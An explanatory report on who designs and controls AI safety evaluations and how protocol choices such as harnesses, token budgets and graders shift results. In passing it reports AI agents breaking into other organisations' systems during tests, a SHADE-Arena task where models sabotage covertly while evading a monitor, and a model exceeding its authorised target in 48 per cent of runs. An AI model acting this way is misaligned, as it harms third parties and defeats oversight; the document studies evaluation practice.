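# Who controls the methods of AI safety evaluations: developers, their partners and independent evaluators

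## How AI safety evaluations are made and who takes part

An AI safety evaluation examines an AI model, or the company that builds it, to find out whether the model could do serious harm and whether the measures against that harm work. Most of these models are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the simplest case, someone gives the model questions or tasks, scores its answers and compares the score with a level that would cause concern. The company that builds the model is the developer. An outside organisation or person that tests the model, or reviews the developer's safety work, is an evaluator.

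### What an evaluation can examine

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding a security flaw in a program or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes several ways to do this. The method that requires the fewest resources is a bank of questions with automatic grading. In an agent evaluation, the model also gets tools and works through a long task by itself. A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. This comes closest to testing the concern about misuse, but it is slow, and the Institute does not think it is practical for every danger.

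A model that is capable of something dangerous may still not do it for the public, because the developer has trained it to refuse or has put filters around it. Safeguard tests measure how well these protections work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes capability assessments and "mitigations assessments" as the two stages of a typical developer's risk assessment. Propensity tests measure how likely a model is to behave in unwanted ways, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned to it.

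Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. Organisations use the word differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), treats red-teaming as another name for safeguard testing. The AI Security Institute's expert red-teamers probe capabilities as well as safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates red-teaming from "subject-matter expert probing", in which specialists try out their own scenarios and report in surveys how much the model helped. Readers who are told only that outsiders red-teamed a model therefore can't tell what those outsiders examined.

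Some evaluators review a company's practices, or the argument and evidence behind its claim that a model is safe, without testing the model themselves. METR (2026), a non-profit that studies advanced AI systems, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the dangers of automated research and development. OpenAI asked for a similar review when it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The company had retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and it invited outsiders to criticise the method because few of them had the infrastructure to repeat the work. OpenAI says that it changed the procedure in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. The reviewers influenced how the experiment was done, but OpenAI had already chosen the experiment.

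### The decisions in a protocol

Someone has to write a test's protocol before anyone can run the test. The International Network defines the protocol as the operating procedures: which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the output. A broader definition also includes the decisions around those procedures, from why the test is run to what the public may read afterwards. Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and an evaluator will test whether it helps with hacking.

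Evaluators first need a specific question. "Does it help with hacking?" is too vague, because it could refer to an untrained person using the model's advice to break into a small firm's network, or to the model finding an unknown flaw in widely used software on its own. If the evaluator chooses the untrained person, the AI Security Institute would want prompts that sound like such a person, taken from recorded conversations if possible.

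Whoever designs an evaluation also chooses which risks it covers. Hacking involves several skills, and the Institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another. A poor result on cracking encryption is weak evidence about a model's ability to attack websites, so evaluators who leave out an area will learn little about it from the test.

The evaluator also needs a particular version of the model. Outside testers often receive an early snapshot because the final version may not exist until shortly before release. The Institute has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, but it concedes that nobody has yet defined how similar a proxy must be to the final model.

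The evaluator's level of access is decided separately, and it affects what a test can measure. If a model refuses to help with a break-in while its safeguards are on, the evaluator learns something about the safeguards but very little about whether the model is capable of helping. The Institute therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, alongside the version meant for release. It also asks to be able to switch safeguards off and train the model further. OpenAI says that its outside testers in cybersecurity and biosafety had models with and without safety mitigations, and that several organisations could read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

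Then someone picks the tasks. A common choice is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A machine can easily check whether the model has succeeded. But this task is much better suited to testing what a model can do alone than what an untrained person can do with its help. An evaluator who uses it for the second question, because it is cheap and can be scored automatically, ends up answering the first. The International Network warns of this drift towards tasks that a machine can score.

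Elicitation means trying to bring out what the model can do, through better prompts, more computing time per answer, further training or a better harness (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions). An evaluation understates the model's skill if evaluators put too little effort into elicitation, and overstates it if they tune on the tasks that count towards the result. The Network's rule of thumb is to tune on 70 to 80 per cent of the items and keep the rest unseen for the final run. With 100 hacking tasks, only 20 to 30 would then produce the published figure.

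Even when a model either finds the flag or does not, its score depends on how the evaluator counts repeated attempts. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten scores 10 per cent on a task if the evaluator averages the attempts, and full marks if any success counts. The average describes typical performance, but the any-success score may matter more if an attacker can simply try again.

Someone must set a threshold before a score can be judged alarming or reassuring. For example, the protocol might require stronger safeguards before release for any model that solves half of the medium-difficulty tasks. The AI Security Institute wants to set such thresholds in advance, based on a detailed account of how harm could come about, but in *Early lessons* it called this a longer-term ambition.

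A short schedule can override many of these considerations. The Institute estimates that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting, while full expert red-teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. That leaves too little time for the uplift study, although it was the best match for the question about an untrained person. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and cut its plans to fit, but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, puts the time often needed at 20 business days or more.

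The last stage is reporting, which covers who writes up the result, in how much detail, and who may change the text. Before the model arrives, the AI Security Institute drafts the form of its report, the methods, and the headline claims it expects to make. This is a kind of preregistration, the scientific practice of recording a plan before collecting data. The institute leaves the final prompts and settings open because elicitation can begin only once the evaluator has the model.

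### Who does the testing, and who pays

A developer's own staff test its models first. The company pays them and decides what internal access they get. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

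Developers also buy testing from contractors, who get access under a contract and promise confidentiality. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Non-profits can be contractors too. FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges commercial developers market rates where practical, to avoid subsidising them. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline it. The company says that no payment depends on the result.

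METR is the best-known evaluator that takes no money from AI companies. It relies on donations and a small income from a contract with the European AI Office, and it has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. However, it takes part by invitation, and the companies give it model access and large amounts of free usage. METR has disclosed, as NPR reported, that these benefits give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

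Apollo Research, often mentioned alongside METR, specialises in testing AI models for deception. It began under a non-profit sponsor but announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It now has investors and a product arm that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, while philanthropy still supports part of its research. Like METR, it needs the developer's consent to work on unreleased models.

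Government institutes are publicly funded. The AI Security Institute tests models before release by arrangement with their developers, and it can draw on national security information that private evaluators lack. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also works with OpenAI.

Academics without an invitation from a developer are in the weakest position. They can use a released model as any customer would, or download one that the developer has made public. A university salary or research grant usually funds their work. Speakers at the Stanford workshop complained that these researchers lack the legal protection that software security researchers have gained. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "safe harbours" to protect evaluators from legal action for testing in good faith. Uninvited academics can choose their own methods because they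 don't need a developer to approve their questions, but working independently also means they don't get the helpful-only model.

### Where the results go

Much of what outside evaluators find reaches the public through the developer. When a company releases a new model, it often publishes a system card, a report that includes safety test results and may summarize outside evaluators' findings. NPR found that details of how the testers reached those findings can be scant.

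Some evaluators publish their own reports. METR published one on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Apollo Research published one on OpenAI's o1, both after OpenAI had reviewed the text for confidentiality and accuracy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, opens with a statement that, except where noted, METR removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers cannot check such a statement, but without one they have no indication of whether important material was removed.

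Developers use the results to fix and retest a model before deciding on its release. They may add filters or restrict who can use the model if it scores high on hacking, and may postpone the launch if it shows signs of deceptive behaviour. Governments use the results to prepare for future developments. The results do not certify that a model is safe, and the AI Security Institute considered the science too young for that.

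### From GPT-4 to the pledges of 2026

Outside testing of this kind started small. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team tested whether the model could copy itself and keep running without human help, and found the versions it tried ineffective at this. It did not have the final version and could not train the model for the task. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement in its system card that a reliable judgement would need both the final version and such training. The post also quotes METR's description of its early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as informal pilots, with no formal arrangements for access.

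The British institute began building its team in November 2023 and was soon testing models before release. Apollo Research tested o1 in 2024 and reports that by 2025 it had run evaluations for all the major developers. Evaluators later reviewed companies' reasoning. In October 2025, METR published its account of the gpt-oss review and a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. For the Frontier Risk Report of early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

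In the summer of 2026 it emerged that AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In September the two companies promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a METR team in October. OpenAI set out its terms a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but they fell short of the promise, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

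More outsiders now run tests, and they have better access than in 2023. But even an honest evaluator could be running the hacking test on tasks the developer picked, against a pass mark the developer set. It may therefore matter who wrote the protocol, even if someone else runs it.

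## Control over design and control over execution

An evaluator can be independent in at least four separate ways, and may be independent in some of them but not others. A company can call a test of its model independent because the people who ran it work elsewhere, or because it did not pay them, but readers cannot tell from either fact who chose the tasks.

Evaluators are organisationally independent if the developer cannot hire, instruct or dismiss them. They are financially independent if their income does not depend on the developer through fees, investment or the prospect of further work. They are methodologically independent if they choose the question, tasks, elicitation, scoring and pass mark. They are editorially independent if they decide what to publish and the developer cannot delay, cut or veto the text.

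In the hacking test, a university laboratory might accept no money from the developer, run 100 tasks that the developer sent, apply the developer's scoring rules and publish everything it finds. The laboratory would be independent in organisation, finance and publication but have no say over the method. If the developer instead hired a security firm and let it design the whole test, on condition that the report went to the developer alone, the firm would control the method but have neither financial nor editorial independence. Even an employee can have some freedom of method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among its member companies, allows a developer's own staff to carry out an "open-ended assessment" if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests.

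All four parts concern the evaluator's relations with the developer and leave out material resources. A test needs a model, computers to run it on and money for both, and whoever supplies these can often stop supplying them.

### Design authority and infrastructure authority

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework around that dependence. It distinguishes design authority (the power to decide what to test and how) from infrastructure authority (control over the computing power, data, money and model access an evaluation needs).

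Design authority has two levels, framework authority and content authority. Whoever holds framework authority decides what counts as harm, which metrics and automatic scorers to use, and how to analyse the results. Content authority is the lesser power to supply tasks, data or languages within a framework that someone else set. For example, an evaluator who writes 20 new break-in puzzles for a developer's hacking test has content authority. The developer keeps framework authority if it still decides that only a complete break-in counts and that a score under half is safe.

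Control over design and control over infrastructure can combine in four ways. An evaluator that has both is in "constrained independence", where the constraint is that money or volunteers may still run short. An evaluator that designs its own evaluation but does not control the infrastructure is in "dependent innovation". An organisation that runs tests written by others is in "execution without design". Participants who control neither and contribute labour or data to somebody else's evaluation are in "extractive collaboration".

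Adan and colleagues applied this scheme to African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories, found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept twelve projects. Three researchers independently coded every project using public documents, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They also rated the independence of the African participants. A participant rated "none" has no documented control over what to test, how to run it or what to publish. One rated "minimal" contributes content but cannot run or continue the evaluation. A team rated "partial" controls design and publication but relies on infrastructure that someone could withdraw. A team rated "high" controls design, execution and publication and lacks only resources.

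| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya in the multilingual joint test, 2025 | External | External | None |
| Kenya in the joint test of AI agents, 2025 | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech audit of medical models; Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench (language benchmarks) | African-led | External | Partial |
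| Qhala's critique of a medical benchmark; Rwandan review of AI in universities | African-led | None used | Of critique or analysis only |
| Lelapa's InkubaLM (language model and tests) | African-led | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird (speech recognition); SAfriSenti (sentiment analysis) | African-led | African-led | High |

Uhura comes closest to the situation of an evaluator dealing with a developer. Masakhane, an African research community, designed the benchmark by translating tests of science knowledge and truthfulness into six African languages, and ran it on OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services. OpenAI gave free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published independently, but it saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and either company could have ended its access. Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation, paid for its computing with a foundation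 grant. The coders treat a grant as the evaluator's own resource because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count a company's credits as partial control at most.

Computing power was not always the obstacle, since the Barcelona study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, and ten people from African institutions are listed as co-authors for collecting images, but the paper documents no role for them in the design or analysis.

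The main finding is that evaluators with authority over design but not over infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This is weaker than it sounds because, as Adan and colleagues concede, they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, which partly builds the link into their definitions. The problem seems to go further than they allow. Their rule for "partial" describes a team that controls its design but depends on infrastructure others can withdraw, so such a team could not have scored "high" whatever the documents showed. The cases do show that evaluators rarely hold both kinds of authority, as only two of the twelve projects did. None of the benchmarking projects documents access to a model before its release, or to the internals of a proprietary one.

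If the African pattern were only a matter of scarce resources, institutes in rich countries should control both design and infrastructure. To test this, the second half of the study coded what each of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes did in the network's three published joint tests, of November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The United States did not take part in the last one, which leaves 29 records. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya and Canada have no documented model run in any of the three. The EU AI Office ran hacking tests in July 2025 but has no recorded part in designing them.

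Kenya had authority over content in that exercise but almost no control over execution. Its staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, making Kenya one of only two members outside the leadership to contribute any. Singapore then ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. The automatic scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scoring model, and for most types of risk the disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best able to notice a bad judgement in Kiswahili had little control over the scorer. Adan and colleagues rightly do not claim that the division of authority caused these errors. In the February exercise, the scorer did worst on Japanese, with 18.9 per cent disagreement, even though Japan had co-led that exercise and run its own tests.

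Because the study relies on documents, it may have missed roles that no report mentions. The records also don't show whether Canada was kept from running models or preferred to leave that to others. Two of the three joint tests also appear among the twelve African cases, so the two datasets overlap. A larger gap is that the study provides little evidence about what developers control when they write the tests of their own models, because African teams led the design of eight of the twelve projects and government institutes led the joint tests. The first two joint tests used models such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large, which anyone can download.

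The scheme therefore applies to pre-release testing only by analogy. A developer controls access to its unreleased models, so no outside evaluator can hold full infrastructure authority over one. Under the coding rules of Adan and colleagues, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute would both count as dependent innovation when they test such models, with partial independence at best.

### What developers ask outsiders to do

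How much control an evaluator needs over the design of an evaluation depends on the evaluator's job. The Frontier Model Forum describes three, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the evaluator checks the developer's tests and its conclusions from them. It can rerun the tests, review whether they measure what they are meant to, or trace the argument from the results to the claim that the model is safe. In a robustness assessment, the evaluator examines the same safety claims with its own methods, which may include trying to break the safeguards. Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff it lacks, as when a biologist designs a test for the company's internal use.

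An evaluator who repeats a test needs no methodological independence, because the task is to use the same prompts and scoring rules on a near-identical model. The evaluator must still be separate from the people who developed the model and free to report a mismatch. According to the Forum, replications reveal errors in the original set-up, biased scoring, and models whose answers change with trivial rewording. But if the original test measured the wrong thing, a faithful replication will repeat that mistake.

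Methodology reviewers can catch that mistake. They might object, for instance, that a capture-the-flag exercise measures skill at puzzles more than skill at attacking real systems. The Forum, however, describes them as "working within the developer's framework rather than proposing new approaches". They can criticise the developer's tests, but they have no results from tests it never ran. They need editorial independence most, because without it the developer can keep their objections from the public.

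A robustness assessment needs methodological independence by definition. Although the Forum lists "independence of judgment" among the marks of any good assessment, for supplementation it stresses expertise and smooth integration with the company's own teams, which is close to the opposite of independence. Those priorities are reasonable for a consultant, but a reader who sees outside biologists named in a system card may wrongly assume that they tested the developer's claims, when they helped to write the developer's test.

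The developer also chooses which of these jobs to commission. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while models near a threshold might also benefit from a robustness assessment. But the developer judges that distance mainly by its own tests. If those tests understate the model's capabilities, the developer will commission only targeted confirmation for a model that also called for a robustness assessment.

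In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further, calling for auditors to define the metrics and criteria "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". The disagreement extends beyond company practice to standard-setting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, urged the US standards agency NIST to draw on the Forum's account of third-party assessment in a planned standard for testing AI (*FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard*, 2025).

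### Can honest execution repair a biased design?

The worry about developers' control over design rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Choices in the design of an evaluation strongly affect its result.
2. People with an interest in the result tend to make those choices in their own favour.
3. Honest execution does not undo the effect of those choices.
4. So independent execution alone does not make an evaluation independent.

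The next two sections review the evidence on how much design affects results and on whether authors with a stake in the results favour themselves. Whatever that evidence shows, an evaluation whose protocol the developer wrote lacks methodological independence by definition. The claim about self-interest explains why this matters, since without self-interest a developer's design would still contain errors, but they would not be biased in any particular direction.

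Honest execution doesn't correct for a developer's choice of tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can complete 60 of every 100 hacking tasks that real attackers would attempt, but only 30 of the 100 that the developer selected. Ten honest evaluators who run the selected tasks will each report a score of about 30, and their agreement will make the figure look reliable. Their honesty protects against concealed failures, careless scoring and invented data, but they never see the tasks that would have given a score of 60.

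If an evaluator publishes its protocol, readers can see reasons to trust a biased result less, but they still can't tell what the right result would be. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends disclosing enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to replicate it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says evaluators increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources and the checks on the results. Its list does not include who made the choices or which other designs they tried and dropped. A reader with the listed information could see that the hacking test left out attacks on websites, and discount the result accordingly. But a reader who knows that the tasks were too easy or too narrow still doesn't know what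 the score on better tasks would have been.

Evaluators use judgment when they carry out a protocol. They notice, for example, that a model failed because of a formatting error, or that a slightly different prompt doubles its score. If they are free to investigate and report this, they can repair part of a bad design, and in doing so they take over part of the design. An agreement can forbid this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly restrictive terms could stop evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings. The claim about honest execution is therefore correct for an evaluator who must follow the protocol exactly, and gets weaker as the evaluator gains freedom to depart from it.

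There is one real exception, which concerns the direction of the result. If a developer writes the test, an outsider runs it honestly and the model still looks dangerous, the developer's interest in a reassuring answer gives no reason to doubt the finding. Developer authorship mainly damages good news. (Even here one might hesitate, since a high hacking score also advertises a capable model.)

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

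In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house tests on the other's public models, with some external safety filters relaxed, and each published its findings in August. The tests mainly covered propensities, such as flattering users or helping them cause harm. Neither company designed the tests of its own models, so in this respect the arrangement was the reverse of the one that causes concern.

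*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. For many tests, the team used a lightly modified text-only harness that Anthropic had built and optimised for its own Claude models. OpenAI's models normally call tools in a different way. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts, most often by announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. The team also left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the interface Anthropic's tooling best supported.

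A separate weakness in Anthropic's tooling affected another comparison, even though that test used each company's built-in method for calling tools. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks, a model must finish an innocent job and a harmful side job without a monitoring model noticing the harm. Claude models succeeded at the sabotage far more often than OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own infrastructure, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. The test may therefore have understated how dangerous OpenAI's models were.

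OpenAI (2025) reports similar problems in its tests of Claude models. One test replayed conversations that human red-teamers had developed against particular OpenAI models. Claude did very well, but OpenAI warns that Claude may have other weaknesses that those conversations did not test. For another test, the company chose 60 questions in areas that its own policies prohibit, disguised each in roughly 20 ways, and used an automatic grader to judge the answers. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large sample of the errors by hand, staff concluded that most of this gap came from the grader, which often marked answers as failures when the model had declined or redirected the request in a nuanced way. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude.

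Nothing in the two accounts suggests that either company ran its tests dishonestly. The design still biased the results, and honest execution alone did not correct the bias. OpenAI found the grader's errors because its staff went back to the transcripts and were free to question its scoring. An evaluator told only to run the grader and report the number would have published the gap as a finding about Claude.

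The exchange gives less support to the idea that authors favour themselves. Bowman and colleagues judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, or better. OpenAI's use of replayed conversations probably made Claude look better. Both teams say that the results allow no precise comparison between the companies. Habit and familiarity explain these leanings better than self-interest does, although each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on it, and Anthropic says that it exchanged results with OpenAI before release. Because each company could embarrass the other, both may have held back, which would be hard to detect.

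### Three more hard cases

An unpaid evaluator who runs the developer's script is financially but not methodologically independent. In Adan and colleagues' terms, the evaluator controls execution but not design. The result is a decent replication, from which the public can learn that the developer did not make up or botch its numbers, but nothing more about whether the model is safe.

An evaluation by a paid contractor who may choose any method is probably more informative than one by an unpaid evaluator who must follow the developer's design, because the contractor can discover dangers that even an honest evaluator would miss by following that design. Payment can still bias the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work or become close to its staff. A firm that hopes for next year's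 contract might also pick a gentle test without being asked, making little real use of its freedom to choose. If the contractor publishes its methods, other specialists can check whether it went easy on the model. Without a right to publish, the contractor's evaluation loses most of its advantage over the unpaid one.

Government institutes are the hardest to classify. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, reports that staff specialists from both institutes ran separate but complementary tests during a limited period of access and shared their findings with OpenAI before the model's release. The institutes do well on the four parts of independence. Public money paid for the work, they used their own staff, and they published a report.

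The institutes had no infrastructure authority, though. Access was voluntary, and a company that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next evaluation. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's account of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on industry resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even if nobody censors them. There is no sign that this happened with o1. Whatever anyone's motives, a short access period also rules out slow studies.

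### The case for letting developers write the test

The developer's best argument for control is that it knows the model. Its staff have worked with the system for months, know which prompts and tools bring out its abilities, and can tell a real failure from a technical fault. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes the related point that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots that only had to answer a user's question. The 2025 exchange supports the developer's argument, because Anthropic has as much expertise in testing language models as almost anyone and still handicapped OpenAI's models with an unsuitable harness. A less experienced evaluator would presumably do worse, and its mistakes would tend to make a model look weaker than it is, which is the worse error when testing for dangerous capabilities.

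This argument applies to elicitation and the harness, but not to the rest of the protocol. Knowing how to get the best performance from a model gives a company no special insight into which attacks the public should fear or what score should delay a release. Under the distinction between content and framework, a developer can supply settings, tools and warnings about known faults while the evaluator controls the question, the scoring and the pass mark. OpenAI's playbook is a mild form of such help because it recommends approaches that evaluators can reject.

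Comparability is a more limited reason for developers to design the tests. A company that runs the same tests on each new model can see whether a risk is growing, which is not possible if every outside evaluator invents a new method. The Forum complains that, without technical standards, differences between evaluators' designs make their results hard to compare. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies give their internal tests to outside organizations, which could run them on many developers' models while keeping the contents private. That would be better than each company testing only its own models, but giving every model the same test does not guarantee a fair comparison, as OpenAI found when it replayed to Claude the conversations that had caused problems for its own systems. A stable comparison needs a fixed protocol, but a developer does not have to write it.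 Government institutes have started to agree on common practices, which UK AISI, the British institute, expects to make evaluations easier to compare. The argument therefore works well for tracking one company's successive models but fairly poorly for ranking companies.

The Forum also gives security reasons for limiting what outsiders receive. A full description of a safeguard can help someone defeat it, exact replication may expose trade secrets, and a model with its protections removed is dangerous in careless hands. These are serious reasons to restrict who holds the model and the documents, but they have little bearing on who should choose the questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. This would let the auditors control the method while the developer keeps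 control of the infrastructure. For some risks, secrecy is even a reason to have outsiders design the test, since the Forum acknowledges that in classified fields the developer may lack the data and expertise to write a good one.

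## How choices in a protocol change the result

The case against developer-written tests starts from the claim that the same model can get very different results under different protocols, even when every tester is honest. In 2026, several researchers checked this by keeping the model fixed and changing one choice at a time. The effects they measured ranged from almost nothing to nearly the whole scale.

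### Risks, versions and safeguards

A hacking test that leaves out attacks on websites understates the risk from a model that is good at them, while a test that covers only the model's best area overstates the risk. Neither choice has to be meant to mislead, since the evaluator may simply lack suitable tasks.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) measures a narrow case of this by comparing attacks on AI agents through the data an agent reads with attacks through the schema, the formal description of the agent's tools. When models are ranked by the data attacks alone instead of by whichever attack succeeds more often, 15 of 78 pairs of models swap places, so a buyer who saw only the data test would pick the wrong agent in about one pair out of five.

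The result also depends on which version of the model is tested. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The later checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the Institute's cyber ranges, the simulated networks it uses for hacking tests. If the Institute had tested only the earlier checkpoint, it would have described a less capable model under the same name. An evaluation can also overstate what a model will do, if the developer later trains it to refuse more requests.

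OpenAI wants reports to say how many samples were spoiled by refusals, because refusals can lower a capability score. Safeguards can also distort comparisons between models. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI gives Sol's safeguard setting in this comparison but not Astra's. If Astra had protections that Sol lacked, some of the improvement is due to those protections.

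### Elicitation effort

Inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, is one kind of elicitation effort that is easy to measure. Researchers count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the Institute, gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. They used one simple harness and ran every task five times in each condition. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one condition it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other it was told only that its answer had been saved. The table shows average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench's gain from a larger budget, which is in points on HealthBench's own scale.

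| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end), in tokens | Tested budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
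| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

A larger token budget made a real difference on two benchmarks and hardly any on three. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely. The hacking results come from the Institute's earlier runs on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so those scores are lower bounds. OpenAI notes that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent on one of the Institute's cyber ranges.

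Newer models usually made better use of the large budgets. This weakens the argument that a company can track a growing risk by running the same test on each new model. If the budget stays the same, the test may miss more of the model's ability each year, and the risk will seem to grow more slowly than it does.

Generous conditions can also overstate a risk. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised the model's score by 25.2 points when it was told whether it was right and by 9.3 points when it was not. A hacker usually finds out whether a break-in worked, so it makes sense to give the model feedback in the hacking test. Someone following a model's advice on growing a dangerous microbe might learn of a mistake only after weeks of work, if at all.

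How a tester divides a token budget can matter as much as its size. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares nine ways of splitting 10,000 tokens between writing code, running it and reviewing it. On 15 hard programming tasks, the best split solved 14 and the worst solved one. The worst splits allocated many tokens to review and left few for writing the program. Few testers would choose such splits, so this gap is nearer the maximum than the typical effect.

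### The harness, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, to measure how well AI agents learn. It tests capability rather than safety, but it shows very clearly how much a harness can change a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for the model of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

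The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and only the notes the model selects carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The best score in each harness came from a different level of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with Standard and 98.6 per cent with the adapter, and the gap was wider at every lower level. Across six levels, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with Standard but only from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the adapter, so a tester who had only the adapter would have concluded that reasoning effort barely matters.

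According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the history became too long. OpenAI had found these problems while investigating poor results from an earlier model. When it kept the reasoning and summarised older history instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

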